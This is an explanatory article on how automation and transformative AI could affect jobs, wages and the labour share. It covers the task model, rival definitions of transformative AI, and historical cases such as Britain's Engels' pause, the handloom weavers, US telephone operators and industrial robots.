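# Economic disruption from automation and the case for preparing for transformative AI

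## What is the argument from automation to preparing for transformative AI?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. It can make a society richer as a whole while it lowers the pay of the workers it replaces and moves income towards the people who own the machines. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, such as weaving cloth or adding up figures. Several companies now want to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most or all of the work people do for pay. Some economists, policy researchers and AI developers conclude that governments should start preparing for that outcome before it arrives. Their argument has five steps:

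1. AI takes over a large share of the tasks that people now do for a living.
2. The people it displaces do not regain comparable work quickly enough.
3. The gains go mainly to the owners of capital, who are few.
4. People whose work nobody needs lose bargaining power.
5. Institutions that could soften all this take years to build, so work on them should start early.

The economist Anton Korinek covers most of this argument in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which starts with a diminishing role for labour, then discusses very large productivity gains, job disruption, unequal incomes and eight challenges for policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has focused more on ownership and power. According to Fortune (2026), he warned in a January 2026 essay of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the outsize political influence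 they would bring.

Only parts of the argument can be checked today. The claims that AI will take over a large share of tasks and that displaced people will not find comparable work in time are both forecasts, although the second relies on a factual claim about how workers fared when earlier machines replaced them. The step about capital is partly factual, because records show who owns shares and data centres today, but whether the gains from AI will go to those owners or into wages and lower prices is a forecast. The step about bargaining power is also a forecast, and it is harder to test because it depends on a theory of why employers and governments listen to workers.

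The conclusion that preparation should start early combines a factual claim, that new taxes, benefit systems and public funds are slow to set up, with a policy judgement. That judgement depends on what preparation costs, how much harm a late start would do, and how much weight one gives to security and equality, so no forecast can settle it.

A person can favour preparing for transformative AI without thinking that the forecasts are likely to come true. In the *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked fellow economists to assume that transformative AI exists and to reason from there. They defend the exercise as the study of a "non-zero probability scenario". That is enough to justify writing papers, but it is a weaker reason for a government to spend money, since many bad outcomes have a non-zero probability and a finance ministry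 would want at least a rough idea of the odds.

People who reject the argument reject different parts of it. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) sorts the participants into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed, including Korinek and Amodei, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. The patient, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread through the economy over several decades, which would give workers and institutions far longer to adjust. They therefore recommend a "wait and see" policy with better data collection and some targeted repairs to social programmes. The excited, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, think AI will create more work than it removes.

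These camps disagree about jobs, which leaves the question of ownership open. If wages grow more slowly than output, income can shift towards the owners of capital even if every displaced worker finds a new job. Someone who agrees with the patient or the excited camp about employment could therefore still worry about who receives the gains.

### The terms

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reviewing a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews contracts, calls clients, drafts letters and sits in on negotiations.

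If the lawyer's firm buys software that reviews contracts from beginning to end, that is automation, and economists count the software as capital, along with buildings and machinery. If the software only marks the unusual clauses and the lawyer, now working twice as fast, still decides what to do about them, that is augmentation, which makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still performs. Both can happen in the same office, so *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, counts individual performances of a task, with some contracts going to the machine outright and others to a lawyer who uses it. In the paper's model, the cost saving on a contract is the same either way. The two differ in who receives the money, because automation moves the whole wage bill for that contract to capital, however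 small the saving that prompted the switch.

Augmenting workers does not guarantee that they keep their jobs. A firm whose lawyers work twice as fast needs fewer of them unless its clients want many more contracts reviewed. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much.

The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. Workers' pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and workers receive 60. If income doubles to 200 and workers receive 80, the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but workers' pay rises by a third. People arguing about whether AI will make workers poorer often confuse the labour share with the level of pay.

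AI exposure is a rating of how much AI could, or already does, perform or help with an occupation's tasks. Office jobs tend to score high and construction work low. The rating may count tasks that AI would only speed up as well as tasks it would take over, so a high score does not mean that a job will disappear. Tawil treats task-based estimates like these as an upper bound on the disruption that current models could cause.

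Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform all economically valuable work, given enough computing resources (compute). The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo describes it as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of useful work. But some work may not be worth the compute needed to automate it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gives the example of an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists and is available at any hour, but uses so much compute that the same resources would do more good elsewhere. People would then go on working as therapists even though AI could replace them.

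Full automation is a state of the whole economy in which machines can do every task and production no longer depends on human labour. Some people might still work, much as some people bake their own bread when they could easily buy it. Reaching full automation requires the recipe, enough compute and, for physical work, enough machinery for AI to control.

### Two meanings of "transformative AI"

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that writers have generally defined AGI by what the technology can do and transformative AI by its effects on society. The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or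 more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later stressed that this means a far larger change than people usually have in mind when they speak of a "4th industrial revolution".

Because that wording leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
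- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI. A system that sped up science enormously but could do little else would qualify, even if most people kept their jobs.

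The stricter definition came ten years later, from the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that allows unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and so to automate human labour fully if people put it to use. The paper immediately follows this with Karnofsky's sentence about the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as though it expressed the same idea. The two ideas are different, and the paper's own model shows how much they differ.

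In that model, output requires physical capital and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. If AI can perform only some of the essential tasks without people, people move into the rest. Their work is scarce and therefore well paid, and in the long run labour keeps a stable share of income. If AI can perform all the essential tasks, human work no longer limits output and the labour share falls towards zero. An AI system able to do the tasks that accounted for 60 per cent of the world's wages in 2016 would comfortably pass Karnofsky's test, but in Growiec and colleagues' model it would count as partial automation, in which labour remains a main source of income.

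The meaning of a claim about transformative AI therefore depends on the definition used. "Transformative AI would end most people's reliance on wages" nearly follows from the strict definition, given a few assumptions about how the economy works, but is an open question under Karnofsky's looser one. The looser threshold is also easier to reach, so any forecast of when AI will cross it should give an earlier date and a higher probability. A writer who takes the date from the loose definition and the consequences from the strict one will make the case for preparing look stronger than it is. This is a real risk because both usages are current. In the same month that Growiec and colleagues published the strict definition, Korinek and colleagues described AI as having transformative effects in a scenario where it performs almost half of today's cognitive work.

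Thresholds that count tasks are also weak because the list of tasks keeps changing as people stop doing some and take up others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people performed in 1800. Karnofsky makes the test definite by fixing the list at 2016, but an economy could pass it with most adults still in work, as ours passed the equivalent test for 1800. The terms are clearer if "transformative AI" is kept for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and "full automation" for when machines can do every task.

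### Three kinds of disruption

Public debate about AI and work conflates three outcomes that can occur separately: job loss in particular occupations, lasting unemployment across the economy, and the end of labour as a main source of income.

Job loss in particular occupations is the narrowest of them. Translators may lose their livelihoods while hospitals and building firms are short of staff, and total employment may hardly change. The translators are still harmed, because skills do not transfer easily. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who would find it difficult to become an electrician. Tawil quotes a forecast of this kind from Amodei, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The forecast alone does not imply that those people would stay out of work, but Amodei separately bets that new jobs will not fully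 make up for the losses.

Lasting unemployment across the economy means that for years many more people look for work than find it, whatever their occupation. Duration matters as much as the rate, because a recession can push unemployment to 10 per cent temporarily, whereas a permanent fall in the demand for labour would keep it there.

Labour could stop being a main source of income even if nearly everyone still had a job, with most income coming from ownership instead. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, people may go on working for positive wages, on average higher than before, while labour's share of income tends to zero because income from compute grows much faster. Growiec and colleagues argue that whether a collapsing labour share comes with mass unemployment depends on factors such as how many people would accept work at any wage and how quickly robotics advances.

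Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) uses a similar set of tiers. The lowest has unemployment of about 5 per cent with heavy turnover between jobs, the middle has about 10 per cent, and the highest has unemployment above any historical peak, with the link between work and income strained or broken. Because the main trigger is the unemployment rate, the framework would miss an economy where people keep their jobs while their share of income shrinks. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

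These outcomes require different preparations. Retraining can help a translator when other employers are hiring, but it does little when few are, and it does not change who owns the capital. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting restructuring worse, because they would make people's incomes depend more on employment at a time when they may need to depend on it less.

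## How does automation take work from people, and what gives work back?

Automation can hurt workers for a few years or permanently reduce their income, depending on what it does to the demand for labour. Economists usually study this with the task model. Joseph Zeira set out its basic form in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it in papers from 2018 and 2019.

### The task model

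In the model, an economy's output comes from many tasks, and firms assign each task to labour or capital, whichever costs less. If a lawyer costs 90 dollars an hour and reviews three contracts in that time, each review costs the firm 30 dollars. If software can do an equally good review for 24 dollars of computing, the firm switches to software.

Korinek and colleagues write the rule as an inequality. Capital performs a task if

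capital's productivity ÷ labour's productivity > rental price of capital ÷ wage

where both productivities refer to that particular task. A task can therefore move to machines because the machines improve, because capital gets cheaper or because wages rise. The machine does not have to be better than the worker. A slow program can still win if the computing it needs costs very little, while Restrepo's excellent but compute-hungry AI therapist loses to a human one.

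### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Once the software does the reviews, the firm pays 24 dollars per review to the owners of software and computers instead of 30 dollars to a lawyer. The resulting fall in the demand for labour is called the displacement effect.

The other 6 dollars are a saving, which starts the productivity effect. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) describe how lower costs tend to lower prices, so customers can buy what they bought before and spend what is left on goods and services that other people produce. Much of this new demand is for existing occupations. For example, a client who saves on legal fees may hire a plumber. In his lecture slides *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning argues that forecasters have repeatedly missed these gains because the losers are concentrated and easy to see, while the gainers are scattered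 across the economy. Forecasters were often right about which occupations would shrink, but wrong to predict a collapse in the overall demand for labour.

The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) finds that such tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. The productivity effect also raises the demand for labour, but it returns no tasks to people. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that US statistical agencies did not list web designers before 1990, data scientists before 2018 or sommeliers before 2010. New work can also come from changing tastes, as with sommeliers.

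New work often pays well. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, attribute this to its need for new kinds of expertise that few people have at first. They also trace new work to surges in demand at particular times and places. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the same name gives the example of factories built in the United States during the Second World War, which seem to have helped local workers into better-paid and more specialised jobs.

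In the model, new tasks need not appear as fast as old ones disappear, or go to the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. Korinek and colleagues let users of their model choose the assumed rate of replacement, from no new tasks to one for every task automated.

### What has to happen for wages to hold up

Rearranging the definition of the labour share gives an identity that holds exactly at every date:

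average wage = labour share × output per worker

In an economy that produces 100,000 dollars per worker and pays out 60 per cent of it in wages, the average wage is 60,000 dollars. If automation cuts this labour share to 55 per cent, output per worker must rise by 9.1 per cent (0.60/0.55 = 1.091) to keep the average wage the same. If output per worker grows by only 5 per cent, the average wage falls to 57,750 dollars, and if it grows by 20 per cent, the average wage rises to 66,000 dollars.

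The identity is true by definition and cannot predict anything by itself, but it shows which quantity each of the three effects changes. Displacement lowers the labour share, reinstatement raises it, and the productivity effect raises output per worker. Output per worker can also rise because the economy builds more machines per worker, and this matters a great deal.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. Workers lose all the wages they earned from the task, but the savings are too small to create much demand elsewhere.

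A worked example shows how much this can lower wages. An economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. Machines take over tasks with a wage bill of 5 and do them for 20 per cent less, the same saving as on the contracts. To keep the arithmetic simple, spending on each task stays a fixed fraction of income and the number of machines does not change. The labour share falls to 55 per cent. The saving is only about 1, and part of it is lost because the same stock of capital must now cover more tasks. Income rises by less than 1 per cent and the average wage falls by about 8 per cent.

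If the machines did the same tasks for a tenth of the workers' cost, income would rise by almost 12 per cent. That is more than the 9.1 per cent needed to keep the average wage from falling, so the average wage would rise by about 2 per cent. Workers lose the same number of tasks in both cases, but a machine that saves only a little money can leave the average worker worse off than one that saves a lot.

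### Why complementary tasks protect workers

In the example, people spent a fixed fraction of income on each task. In reality, people change what they buy when prices change, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how much. It is the percentage by which the quantity of one task rises, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

Building a house takes drawings and bricklaying. Say that a customer spends equal amounts on each, and that software then cuts the price of drawings to a quarter of its former level relative to bricklaying. The ratio of spending on drawings to spending on bricklaying changes by

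(relative price)^(1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of spending on drawings to spending on bricklaying is the square root of a quarter, or one half. Drawings now take a third of the budget and bricklaying takes two thirds. The customer orders more drawings than before, but drawings are a poor substitute for bricklaying, so the extra orders do not make up for the lower price and part of the money saved goes to bricklaying. Economists call such tasks gross complements. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio would rise fourfold and bricklaying would take only a fifth of the budget.

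When tasks are complements, the work that people still do becomes what Korinek and colleagues call the "weak link", and it attracts a growing share of spending. Their model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the return on capital does not change and no new tasks appear, complementarity restores about 29 per cent of the labour share lost to displacement when automation halves the cost of the tasks it takes over, and 90 per cent when it cuts that cost to a hundredth. In this model, very cheap machines are therefore good for the labour share as long as people keep some tasks essential to production, which they would not under full automation.

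The same elasticity is relevant to Tawil's doubt that cheaper legal services would make companies twice as litigious. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand for a task that AI makes easier grows enough to reabsorb roughly half of the labour saved, and the other half has to move to other work.

How reassuring this is depends on an elasticity that economists do not know well. The value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 estimate across only three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues report other estimates both above and below one. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), the effect of AI on wages depends on a related elasticity, between labour and AI. AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come largely from older machines, and the worry is that AI could replace people more easily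 than those machines did.

### Can the average wage fall?

The 8 per cent wage cut in the worked example depended on the number of machines staying fixed. In the 2019 published version of *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning conclude that new technology will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machinery, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete, and that the economy can add capital without paying capital owners a higher return.

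The reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Leaving aside materials, workers receive what remains of output after firms have paid for capital:

total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation) × capital

Better technology gets more output from the same inputs. Firms may respond by adding capital, but they stop when the last machine produces just enough to cover its cost, so the extra capital takes none of the gain. Existing capital earns the same return as before, so all of the gain goes to workers. Manning's intuition is that the economy can build more machines but not more people, and the gains go to whatever is in fixed supply. This holds whether the technology replaces workers or assists them.

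In the worked example, the machines that save 20 per cent would now raise the average wage by about 2 per cent instead of cutting it by about 8. The labour share would still fall to 55 per cent. But the economy would need about a quarter more capital than it started with, and someone would have to finance and build it.

Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that Herbert Simon had the core of this result in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Simon also saw the exception, which is that automation that needs much more capital could make capital scarce, raise interest rates and lower real wages.

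Economists disagree about how likely that is. Caselli and Manning mention the possibility but see no clear reason for it, because in most standard models the long-run interest rate depends on how patient people are and how fast the economy grows. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo assume instead that households hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return. Automation then has to raise the return on capital to get the machines it needs, and Moll wrote in a comment on the Digitopoly post that the result no longer holds in this case. The loss to workers can be large. Korinek and colleagues calculate that when labour receives 60 per cent of income, each 1 per cent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the wage by about two thirds of a per cent. Manning notes that if wages did fall for this reason, the problem would be too little investment in machines. Discouraging investment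 would then be an odd remedy.

Capital can also be scarce for years before it becomes plentiful. Caselli and Manning compare only economies that have finished adjusting. The adjustment may take decades, as it does in the economy that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo describe. In one of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, AI raises the average wage by 1.9 per cent, but would raise it by 5.5 per cent if capital had fully adjusted.

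Caselli and Manning accept that wages could fall in two cases, though they regard both as different from the usual story of machines replacing people. In the first, the scarce input is something other than capital. If robots required a rare mineral, for example, its owners could collect the gains that would otherwise go to labour. In the second, new technology weakens competition, so firms could keep the gains by raising their prices further above their costs. Caselli and Manning set aside the case of robots identical to people, in which labour would no longer be scarce.

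### Who is behind the average

Caselli and Manning point out that the average wage can rise while most workers lose, and that some kinds of worker might find no demand for their labour even at a wage of zero. In their model, at least one type of worker must gain, but that type could be a very small group.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Jackson and Kanik (2026), shows how such a split could arise. Their model includes workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders, workers who help build AI, such as machine learning engineers, and workers in neither group, such as nurses. Replaceable workers compete directly with AI, so their pay falls in absolute terms as AI gets cheaper, even while total output rises. Nurses' pay grows in line with output, and engineers' pay grows faster. The gap between engineers and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI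 is, not on the size of either group. Retraining half of the translators would therefore help those who moved but would not narrow the gap for the rest.

Caselli and Manning are more hopeful about the long run. They argue that if people can move freely between occupations, wages in all of them must rise or fall together, and everyone gains. As evidence, Manning compares changes in employment and wages across US occupations from 1980 to 2012. Employment shifted enormously while relative wages changed little, as we would expect if workers eventually go where the jobs are. However, much of that shift happens because young people stop entering declining occupations, which doesn't help someone who has already spent twenty years in one.

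### Expert and inexpert tasks

Automation can also push pay in opposite directions in jobs that look equally exposed to it. In 1980 accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers would later take over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, report what had happened to them by 2018:

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
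|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine does not, whereas the usual assumption is that firms can assign tasks one at a time. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with reconciling difficult accounts. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the pricing and record-keeping that had once required training. Counting and stocking remained, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

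Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by scoring official task descriptions for how specialised their vocabulary was and comparing the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, although their wages did not fall.

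This correlation could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also predicted how computers would change each occupation using only the routine tasks it had in 1977. Occupations whose routine tasks had been their most expert work later lost expertise and pay, while those whose routine tasks had been the easy part gained both. The employment results are less certain. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk got more done and employers didn't need the extra work, not because too few people were qualified.

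Automating a task can help people in one job and hurt people in another. Software that proofreads well may help a professor, for whom proofreading is a chore, but hurt an editorial assistant, for whom it is expert work. Automation's effect on a single occupation can also change over time. Inventory systems of the kind Amazon pioneered took much of the thinking out of warehouse work and opened it to many more people. Amazon now plans to have robots do much of the physical work as well, and Autor and Thompson expect the remaining warehouse jobs to become more technical, better paid and harder to get.

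## What did earlier automation do to workers?

Two centuries of mechanisation have made workers in industrial countries far richer. But the gains took decades to reach the first generations of factory workers, and many of the people machines replaced never received them.

### Engels' pause

Britain industrialised first. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

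Allen argues that wages lagged behind output because capital was scarce, though Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why such a shortage would occur. After 1800 new technology raised the demand for mills and machines, and the growing towns needed housing. Firms could not easily use more workers in place of capital, because the two were poor substitutes (Allen puts the elasticity of substitution in 1810 at about 0.2). The return on capital therefore rose from roughly 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow with output.

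Allen fitted this model only to how Britain divided its income in 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduced the timing of the stagnation and recovery in between. When he ran it without population growth, the stagnation disappeared, because the economy no longer had to equip and house so many extra workers. The stagnation is therefore weaker evidence about automation than it first appears, because in Allen's account it required fast technical change, a growing population and scarce capital together, and his model doesn't distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them.

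Historians also disagree about how large the pause was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer estimates of national output and finds that output per worker rose by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Real wages rose by 18 per cent when adjusted with Allen's cost-of-living index. Two other wage series show rises of 35 and 46.5 per cent, which would leave little or no gap between wages and output, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

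Crafts and Allen disagree most about whether income moved from labour to capital. In Allen's main estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. But calculating that share from real wages and real output works only if both are adjusted using the same prices, and Allen adjusted wages by the prices of what workers bought. Those prices fell less than the prices of what Britain produced, because exports such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper. When Crafts corrects for this, labour's share rises slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, and capital's share grows at the expense of landowners. Allen's calculation in current prices avoids the problem and still shows labour's share falling, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, but it relies on older output figures. The evidence that living standards rose slowly is firmer,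 since even Crafts estimates that real wages rose by less than 12 per cent from 1770 to 1820.

### The handloom weavers

While average pay stagnated, the pay of handloom weavers, who mostly wove cotton cloth at home, collapsed.

Machines at first helped hand-loom weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates that in their golden age they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. This fits the task model, which predicts that automating one task can raise pay for complementary tasks. The women who had spun at home did less well. Many former spinners took up weaving, but Allen argues that the new work went mainly to men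 and that many wives and mothers in farming villages were left with no paid work.

High pay also gave inventors a reason to replace the weavers. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 made about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. Allen calculates that such a slow machine could be profitable only because weavers' wages were so high. If they had earned a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, which he estimates would have delayed its adoption until 1822.

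Acemoglu and Johnson report what happened to employment and pay in the cotton industry, with pay in old pence per week:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |

A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

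The number of weavers grew even as their pay fell by more than half. Some weavers valued their independence too much to enter a factory, but most had few alternatives. Lancashire had no other booming industry, and in 1820 the factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving. Hand weaving was also easy to learn, so newcomers kept arriving.

The power loom cannot explain all of this early fall in pay. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, so most of the competition a weaver faced still came from other weavers. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. Weavers and building labourers in Lancashire had earned about the same in 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century, Allen finds, the labourers earned three to four times as much as the weavers.

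### Telephone operators

The figures for weavers combine people who were already in the trade with people who joined it later. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) separates the two groups for a later case, telephone operators. In 1920 operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators with switches that let callers dial for themselves.

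AT&T automated its telephone exchanges one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not, adjusting for larger cities' tendency to switch earlier. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a switch. That removed nearly 2 per cent of jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

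The change hurt the women who were operators at the time. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow those who changed their names when they married. A decade later, former operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than their counterparts in cities that had not switched. Those of any age who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less.

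Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more, particularly teenagers, took lower-paid work as waitresses. The estimated effect on their overall employment is almost exactly zero. But the margin of error is slightly larger than the loss of operator jobs, so by the usual statistical standard the result is also consistent with none of those jobs having been replaced.

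The growth of the other occupations makes that unlikely. Much of the extra secretarial work appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work, created because capable young women had become easier to hire. New work seems to have replaced fewer of the lost jobs in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to expand.

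### What losing a job costs

The 5 per cent figure probably understates what the operators lost. The US census did not ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross could measure only what a woman's occupation typically paid. A former operator who had to take a junior secretarial post at 35 would look no worse off in their data than any other secretary.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left while it was making large job cuts, mostly in the early 1980s. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, they began to lose earnings about three years before they left. Their earnings then dropped sharply, and about five years later they were still earning roughly 25 per cent less.

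These employers were cutting jobs for many reasons, including a deep recession, so the study measures the cost of losing a long-held job, whatever the cause. Automation could plausibly impose a similar cost, since some of what long-serving workers know is useful only to the employer they leave. The cost might be larger if automation lowers demand for their skills everywhere. Workers with only a year or two in their jobs would have less to lose.

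### Industrial robots

Robots that weld, paint and assemble goods spread through manufacturing from the 1990s. They arrived in many industries at once, so no single occupation shows their effect. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo instead compared commuting zones, which are groups of US counties that roughly correspond to local labour markets. Their method has three steps:

1. They measured how many robots per worker each industry adopted, using figures from European countries that were ahead of the United States. This helps to separate advances in robotics from whatever else was happening to an American industry.
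2. They multiplied each industry's figure by its share of local employment before the robots spread, and added up the results. Places with many car workers came out as highly exposed, because car makers use the most robots.
3. They compared changes in employment and wages between more and less exposed zones from 1990 to 2007.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Before 1990, the areas exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas, and the researchers found that the effect of robots was distinct from that of imports from China and Mexico. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, put the total loss by 2020 at about 400,000 jobs, less than half a per cent of US employment.

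The estimate of 0.2 points is for the whole country and depends on a model of trade, because comparing places shows only how one did relative to another. An earlier column, also called *Robots and jobs*, puts the relative loss in an exposed area at 0.37 points of employment, or about six jobs per robot, and 0.73 per cent of wages. But robots in Detroit also make cars cheaper for buyers in Dallas. Comparing the two cities misses that gain, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use the model to include it.

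Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, yet its total employment did not fall. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues apply a similar method to German regions and find that robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. In an earlier version, they estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014.

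The burden also fell on different people than it had among the telephone operators. German manufacturers tended to keep their existing workers and move them to new, often better tasks in the same plant. They hired fewer young people instead, and more of the young went to university. German unions have often accepted modest pay rises in return for job security, which may partly explain why manufacturers kept their workers. AT&T's operators had no comparable protection. Who loses from automation seems to depend partly on how employers and unions handle it.

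### Automation and wage inequality

Total employment can hold up while some groups of workers fall behind. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and country of birth. They estimate the share of each group's work lost to automation between 1980 and 2016, which they call task displacement. The estimate is high for groups that specialised in routine jobs in industries where automation cut labour's share of income.

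Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation had much slower wage growth, and many men without a college degree saw their real pay fall. Task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in relative wages between groups over the period. The result holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for declining unions and firms' growing market power. In their model, automation on this scale raises productivity only modestly, which makes much of it "so-so" automation.

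The 50 to 70 per cent figure covers only pay gaps between groups, such as graduates and non-graduates, and leaves out the large differences in pay within each group. The study also measures displacement indirectly, through falling labour shares and routine work, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross knew which machine had replaced which workers and when. They point out that indirect studies like this one have trouble separating the effect on existing workers from the effect on those who come later.

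### New kinds of work

So far, new work has replaced most of the work lost to automation. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compare US Census Bureau lists of job titles since 1940 and estimate that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Some of the new titles are probably finer divisions of old jobs, so the share of new work may be smaller, but it is still large.

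Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, which a displaced factory worker might hope to enter. Since 1980 it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more in the past four decades than it did before, while technologies that augment workers have not raised demand any more than they did before.

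Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Automation and New Tasks*. They estimate how much displacement and reinstatement changed the demand for labour each year:

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

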